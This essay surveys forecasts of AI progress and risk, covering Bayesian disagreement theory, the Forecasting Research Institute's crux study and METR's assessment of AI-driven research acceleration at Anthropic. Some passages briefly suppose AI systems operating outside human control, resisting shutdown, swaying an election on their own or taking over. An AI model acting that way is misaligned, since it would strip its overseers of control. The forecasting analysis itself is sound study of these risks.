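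Christiano's forecasts have moved since. In November 2026 he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A doubling of the odds in 2025 can't account for a change that large. He says his short-term worry is that companies are increasingly automating AI development. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Five years of evidence has changed his dates much more than his picture of how AI will develop. He had expected something like this, writing in the discussion of the bet, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

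### Why rival theories predict the same few years

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything else to bet on. They looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days". The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors had the same trouble at their workshop in July 2025. They explained why in a joint statement in Asterisk.

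*AI 2027* treats AI as a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. When AI takes over one part of the research process, some other part holds up the work, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. Firms hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems. The paper's predictions differ from the rival theory's only when AI can do nearly everything and no human bottleneck remains. Until then, almost any observation is about equally likely on both theories, so even dramatic news leaves the likelihood ratio close to 1.

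Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their theory predicts slow effects on society even if capabilities advance quickly, so they say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's view of it. They thought it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They are right by the arithmetic, but this also means that capability news can't support their theory, and if it is wrong, its supporters may find out very late. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

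Thirteen months after the joint statement, its economic predictions have held up best. The signatories expected AI to spread gradually and people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, so he has no reason to play down what current systems can do. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. The statement's claim that alignment, the problem of making AI act on its makers' intentions, is unsolved has held up too. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

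The prediction about new science is faring much worse, because the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs have put it in doubt more than two years early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the Riemann proof, by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes also count against the statement's expectation that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that can't work on its own for long.

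If the science prediction has failed, it failed for both camps, and the failure favours one only to the extent that it was less confident in the prediction. The *AI 2027* camp said it agreed "only barely" with the passage containing the prediction, so a failure should count somewhat in its favour. The size of that advantage can't be calculated, because the signatories gave no probabilities for the prediction. If one camp had put the chance of such discoveries at 40% and the other at 10%, the failure would favour the first camp by 4 to 1.

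Other shared predictions can hardly turn out false. The signatories thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also wrote that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. Even if AI falls short on those benchmarks or can reliably book the flight, both statements will still have been true, because an outcome can be possible without happening.

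### When opinions must merge, and how long it takes

Two camps that still disagree after three years may agree after thirty. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, people who see the same evidence must eventually agree. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, the statistician Parmigiani (2012) explains that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

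Two people start with different probabilities, watch the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. After *n* observations, *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. If neither of them ruled out anything that the other thought possible, both should be certain at the start that *d* will shrink to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, goes through the proof, which follows a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that one person gave to all the data so far, divided by the probability that the other gave to the same data. As data accumulate, it settles at some finite number above zero. Once further data can no longer change the ratio, both people must be giving those data the same probability, so they agree about the future.

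Being "too opinionated" means giving zero probability to something the other person thinks possible. Zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. If one person is certain that a coin favours tails when it favours heads, more flips push *d* towards 1, its highest possible value. For the same reason, evidence cannot move anyone who holds that an intelligence explosion is strictly impossible.

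The theorem describes only the long run, so it doesn't say how long the forecasts take to merge. QuantEcon's main example shows how slow this can be. A sceptic initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time, and an optimist expects 89%. The true rate is 65%. (Strictly, a related theorem guarantees merging for a coin of fixed bias.) After 100 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only 6 percentage points, but *d*, which compares their forecasts for the whole future, still averages 0.52. It falls to about 0.26 after 500 flips and 0.06 after 10,000. Halving the disagreement takes about four times as much data.

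Those forecasters agree about the next flip long before they agree about the long run, much as the two AI camps do. But AI forecasters can't collect 10,000 independent observations, as they could by flipping a coin. They have one sequence of events, and many of the observations in it repeat each other. The gap between forecasters also doesn't have to shrink with every observation. In another of QuantEcon's examples, both people should expect the first observation to push them further apart, though the second resolves their disagreement completely.

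Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem assumes that two people start with the same beliefs and then see different private evidence, the reverse of what Blackwell and Dubins assumed. If both people update by Bayes' rule, and their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Kokotajlo and Erdil told each other their figures on a podcast, which is about as close to common knowledge as people get, and they still disagree, so at least one of the other assumptions must fail. Most likely they never had the same starting beliefs, in which case the theorem gives neither of them a reason to change their forecast.

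### When people read the same evidence differently

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that a very small doubt about how likely each piece of evidence is if a given theory is true can be enough to keep people disagreeing for ever. This weakens the argument, often made by economists, that it is reasonable to assume shared starting beliefs because long common experience would produce them. The usual results assume that people have no such doubt.

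Their central example has two possible states of the world, A and B, and an endless stream of signals, each pointing to one or the other. One person starts with a one-third chance of A and the other with two-thirds. Both are almost certain that the signals are informative, but suppose the first expects informative signals to be right 75% of the time and the second expects 80%. If A is true and 75% of the signals point to A, the first person becomes nearly certain of A. The second sees a frequency that fits neither A nor B, concludes that the signals are uninformative, and stays at two-thirds. If 80% point to A, the second becomes nearly certain of A and the first stays at one-third. Whatever the frequency, their estimates remain at least about a third apart.

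These two people have seen the same frequency and expect it to continue, but they disagree about what it means. Before seeing the data, each was almost certain of learning the truth and almost as certain that the other would not learn it.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis, whether disagreement lasts depends on how people treat extreme surprises. If the probability they give to very unexpected frequencies falls off slowly, a tiny doubt can keep them apart, but if it falls off fast, as in a bell curve, their beliefs end up close together. Opinions can also come very close for a long time and then separate again when people start using finer details of the evidence. A period of agreement, like the one between the two AI camps, therefore doesn't prove that their views are merging.

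AI benchmarks can produce this kind of disagreement. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score doesn't show that AI can do the job the test is supposed to represent. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but treats some tests, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Suppose a model gets a perfect score on one of these tests. Someone who starts at 50% for early automation, and thinks such a score is four times as likely if automation is near, moves to 80%. Someone who starts at 10%, and thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely, moves to 11%. In this invented example, one undisputed result widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 69, though neither person has made a mistake.

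It helps to announce updates beforehand, as Christiano does. If both sides write down, before anyone runs the test, how far each possible score would change their forecasts, they find out right away whether they disagree about AI or about the test.

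## The search for questions that would change minds by 2030

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk write down how much each of several dozen possible events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together to find out what evidence should change each side's mind. The organisers wanted questions whose answers would change these estimates and be known by 2030, seventy years before the main question is settled.

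The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030. They might agree about the years up to 2030 but expect different things in the longer run. Or they might disagree about something more fundamental than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Eight weeks of argument

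The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of this group. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the results reflect the views at two ends of the debate rather than those of experts in general.

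Sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI. Both groups then wrote forecasts and argued on an online forum. Each participant also had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. On these calls, both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to the second change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

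*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament also moved neither side materially. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly taken in the arguments about AI. The 2023 project makes that explanation less likely. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the answers matched well. Concerned participants could give the sceptics' arguments that extinction requires many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Sceptics could explain why alignment is hard and why competition makes developers careless. A few people still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and someone can summarise an argument without appreciating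 its strength. But if misunderstanding were the main cause of the disagreement, this much work should have narrowed it more.

Scholars in other fields report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of these scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the AI forecasters could mostly only exchange arguments because the events they disagreed about had not happened yet.

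### Two measures of a useful question

Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for "flash" forecasts, which took ten minutes at most, and four questions that each took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these two probabilities and each participant's current estimate of catastrophe to calculate the probability of catastrophe after a "no".

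To rank the questions, they used two measures. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person should expect the answer to change their own belief. Suppose someone's probability of catastrophe is *p* now and will be *q* once the answer is known. The following formulas reproduce the study's published figures, with logarithms to base 10:

size of update = *q* × log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

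VOI = P(yes) × size of update after yes + P(no) × size of update after no

The size of the update is how much more accurate the person expects the new estimate to be than the old one, measured by a logarithmic scoring rule. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many sceptics were moving between very small probabilities, and they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

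In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The updates have sizes of 0.0536 and 0.0025, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013.

The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, and it has a VOI of 0.244 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The crux in the example is about 5% as informative, even though it could cut that person's estimate by three-quarters. This is typical of the best questions the study found. The median VOI of participants' own most informative questions was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Both figures are probably a little high, because choosing the best of more than thirty hasty answers favours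 those with errors that overstate a question's value.

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink or grow once they know the answer. If their probabilities of catastrophe are *a* and *b*, the calculation is:

gap = (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* / odds of *b*)

VOD = gap now − [*w* × gap after yes + (1 − *w*) × gap after no]

The gap is the sum of what each person would gain in accuracy by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. The weight *w* combines the two people's forecasts of the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back to a probability. If the VOD is positive, the question is a convergent crux and the two people should disagree less after learning the answer, while a negative VOD marks a divergent crux, after which they should disagree more.

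### The best crux closes about 5% of the gap

The standout convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models had certain dangerous autonomous capabilities, broadly meaning that they could keep operating outside human control. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 had this question, in its quick or longer version, as their most convergent. The next most frequent question was the most convergent for only seven pairs.

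The study's main example is the pair for whom the question had its median effect. Their aliases are Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Difference | Gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator reports the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Chance of catastrophe, today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
| Chance of catastrophe, if an evaluator reports them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
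| Chance of catastrophe, if none does by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

The compromise forecast for the crux is about 22%. With that weight, the expected gap is 5.35% smaller than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, while a plain average of the differences gives 21.7.

A positive finding would leave Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap would narrow only if nothing were found by the end of 2030, because Yael would then become less worried. The evidence that would bring them closer together therefore can't arrive before then.

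If Yael's 31.5% chance of a positive finding is right, the expected difference stays at 22.7 points once the answer is known, because nobody can expect their own estimate to fall on average. If Blake's 15% is right, it falls to 20.9 points. The difference is therefore expected to narrow only if Yael overestimates the chance of the finding. For a near-term question to narrow it much more, the two sides would have to disagree sharply about whether something will happen and agree about what it would mean.

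Pairs also vary widely around the median. Another pair, Flint and Riley, could expect the same question to remove 23% of their disagreement, while for many pairs it would make no difference and for a few it would increase their disagreement. Some concerned participants said a positive finding would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time and might prompt governments to act.

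Nobody knows how much of the disagreement several cruxes would resolve together. The study assessed each one separately, and the answers are likely to be linked, so twenty cruxes that each resolve 5% of the disagreement would not resolve all of it. Very low starting estimates also limit how much evidence can be expected to change them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise that estimate above 1%.

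### How reliable the answers are

Some forecasts changed a lot when people spent longer on them. One question was whether, by 2030, AI would kill large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such events was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. The one-hour figure was lower than the group's estimate without such events. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With groups this small, the ranking of most cruxes is also uncertain, though the rankings of the top questions were more stable.

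People may not know how they will update, either. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three participants had just lowered theirs and credited policy attention for the change. Practice won't easily fix this, because a forecaster who says "if X happens, I'll go to 30%" gets no feedback if X doesn't happen, and even if it does, nobody can check whether 30% was right.

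Some of the disagreement may be about wording, as with LEAP's Millennium Prize question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless lab result that technically meets the criteria. They report very different updates but might react identically to the same real event. The answers also all date from spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new, so the same people might choose different cruxes now.

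### Why the two groups wanted different evidence

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4%. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Paul Christiano is one of the five, and nothing in his November 2026 warnings suggests that he has halved his.

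Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. You can't infer that about people whose reasoning you already consider faulty, and the median sceptic would not change their view at all if alignment researchers changed theirs.

Apart from their peers' opinions, the two groups' top cruxes had nothing in common. Sceptics doubted that anything could kill all humans in a short time, so they wanted to know whether a technology capable of it was coming. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments and would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI that deliberately swayed an election on its own. The concerned group took the theory more seriously and asked whether anyone could solve the problem it describes. The median participant in each group gave a 5% chance that,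 by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a solution that should work in principle. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

Much of what people usually argue about was nearly useless as a crux. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half the participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI. Another two of the six were whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI systems, and whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps by itself.

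Much faster growth would matter more, but participants disagreed about the direction of its effect. They estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Such growth would show that AI is very powerful, but also that people can control it well enough to make money from it, so each side could take it as support for its own view.

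Mathematics provides an early test. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. On any ordinary reading it has now done so, most famously with Navier–Stokes. But participants had said that this would hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI succeeded and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. They may have had something more modest in mind than a Millennium Prize problem. Still, by these forecasts the typical concerned participant should now be slightly less worried about extinction, so the participants' underestimate of AI's progress in mathematics doesn't show that everyone should be more worried.

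### Questions that would widen the gap

The most divergent crux was the one about the five alignment researchers. Riley, a concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001%. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and would not change her estimate either way. By the study's measure, the expected difference between them grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

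This result also depends on the compromise forecast. Riley expects good news more often than Claire does, so if Claire is right about the researchers, Riley is likely to end up more worried than today. With the evaluators' finding, Yael expects bad news more often than Blake does, so if Blake is right, Yael is likely to end up calmer. The same reasoning explains much of the ranking. The most convergent cruxes were mostly alarming events, such as a hundredfold fall within a month in the computing power needed for a leading result. Several of the most divergent were reassuring events, including the passage of a set of AI policies proposed by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, which the concerned group thought far more likely than the sceptics did.

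A divergent crux can still be worth answering. Riley would learn a lot from the alignment researchers, and anyone who shares Riley's view of the experts should want to know what the researchers conclude. But a government that commissions research hoping to produce agreement could widen the disagreement instead.

### Disagreements about timing and about evidence

Near-term expectations explain little of the dispute, since Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single crux could account for only 5–10% of it. They found more support for the explanation that the two groups have different long-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping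 the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against wide use of the most powerful systems.

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

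| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Forecasts over a thousand years deserve little trust as predictions, and most evidence about forecasters' accuracy comes from questions that resolve within two years. But these forecasts do show what people believe, and the dispute seems to be partly about timing. In the table, many sceptics say that AI may well go badly wrong, but much later. The timing still matters a lot to a government, because a danger that arrives after 2200 leaves generations to prepare. Some sceptics wanted action anyway, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25%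 chance.

The evidence for deeper differences is looser because it comes from what participants wrote, not from a measurement. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Teshi, a concerned participant, described the resulting styles of argument. Sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, the concerned group lists everything that must go right for it to survive, and each multiplies the probabilities on its list and gets a small number. An event in 2030 could change a probability on either list, but it wouldn't show which list to start from.

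### Finding better cruxes by interview

The 22 participants may have missed better questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for them more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would change the estimate a lot and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming an earlier event had occurred. The interviewers drew these as a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how much each event would raise or lower the chance of the next.

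The interviews produced 75 questions with written resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters rated them. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). However, the popular questions were easy to beat because nobody had chosen them for what they reveal about extinction.

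The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would cause certain severe restrictions on people's lives in some country, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Its average value was 3.6% of the maximum, while the best popular question reached 0.3%. The question with the highest value, 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, but a sceptic who waits for that evidence will be convinced only after many people have died.

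The method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. The superforecasters also rated the questions hastily, some in under a minute, and all eight were relatively sceptical about AI risk. Their ratings therefore show which evidence would change sceptics' minds, but not whether it would bring their views closer to those of people already worried.

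## Disputes about AI capabilities and the automation of AI research

Blake and Yael could expect the answer to their best near-term question to remove only about 5% of their disagreement about catastrophe. Near-term evidence bears more directly on the narrower dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether that speed-up will compound, with each gain making the next one come faster. The answer depends partly on what is already happening inside AI companies, which outsiders first saw in detail in November 2026.

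### Evidence that would change forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. The experts had worked in machine learning or had experience forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

METR defined progress as growth in *effective compute*, measured as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model's performance using the older model's algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from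 2018 through 2023.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. That is far more convergence than any question produced in the dispute about catastrophe.

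Other evidence would do much less to settle the disagreement. The experts and superforecasters in the pilot both thought they would learn little if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts would think a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

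The groups also disagreed widely about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups' estimates rose by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained wide. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

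The pilot had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so these medians could easily be different in a larger study. The pilot's most useful suggestion is to watch long, open-ended research projects rather than more short tests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether progress had accelerated. The team, the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

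The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
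| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it is calculated using only one method of analysis. Choosing a different method can lower the estimate to 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

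The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that some news coverage left out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Messier work may not have improved at the same rate.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the change is not explained by faster growth in training compute.

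Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore examine the estimate of Anthropic's pace but must largely rely on METR's judgment about what caused it, and the dispute is about the cause.

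### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so any speedup must come from algorithms. To double the overall pace of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

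Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' output, so doubling or tripling the pace requires four to nine times the output. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months at this faster pace, researchers would need to work perhaps ten times as fast, each doing ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff, in informal reports, put the figure at about twelve times.

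Those figures are much higher than earlier ones. In METR's tests, software developers were only 4–20% faster with AI. METR (2026) warned in February that this was probably a lower bound, because the study lacked some of the keenest AI users and the tasks where AI would help most. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and no more verbose, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

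Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said that a true fourfold speed-up would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have achieved one. Cotra's estimate is well above fourfold, but it is calculated from METR's result, so it isn't independent evidence that the result is right. The staff reports are independent evidence, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

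### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes its model and the estimates that go into it, so its change of view is unusually easy to trace. The model previously forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons, although nobody knew how long a horizon such a system would need. In August 2026 the project instead gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

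The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which moves the date to November 2027.

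The August update also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If the pace held at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was wrong about China, which by mid-2026 had not visibly merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project. Its biggest quantitative error was about how much public attention AI would receive.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate from METR's assessment that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This comparison covers only one measure, while the August grade covered many. Their main forecast is now for the "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo,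 the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The new dates come from several methods. Extrapolating from the recent pace gives July or September 2027, from Anthropic's figures on automated tasks late 2027, and from self-reported uplift mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. Because most of the methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

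Even the most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. METR's evidence for such a speed-up was an uncertain estimate rather than a direct observation, which limits how far it alone should have moved the forecasters. If METR was five times as likely to arrive at that estimate with a real speed-up of this size as with a much lower one, someone who trusted the August model completely should have raised the 4% to about 17%. To reach 50%, METR would have to have been 24 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues raised their probability further because they also concluded that their model had been wrong, and they were still looking for the reason when they published.

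Patel cites METR's finding and figures from the companies as evidence that AI is already speeding up research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest users of coding agents went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. But the progress in mathematics did more to change Patel's mind. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

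Patel's argument depends on AI research being easy to check. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful new questions. Patel replies that this matters less to AI companies than to mathematicians, because a company wants a better-performing model and does not need a new theory. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. His answer is fair for measuring known abilities but less convincing for deciding what to try next, where METR still finds models weak.

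Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is the most dramatic of the three forecasts. In 2022 he gave a lower chance, 25%, to transformative AI arriving within eighteen years, by 2040. Nobody can say how much of that change came from METR, because he gave no comparable figure shortly before the report. He told Patel that the danger had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", and that the risk of AI taking over within the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

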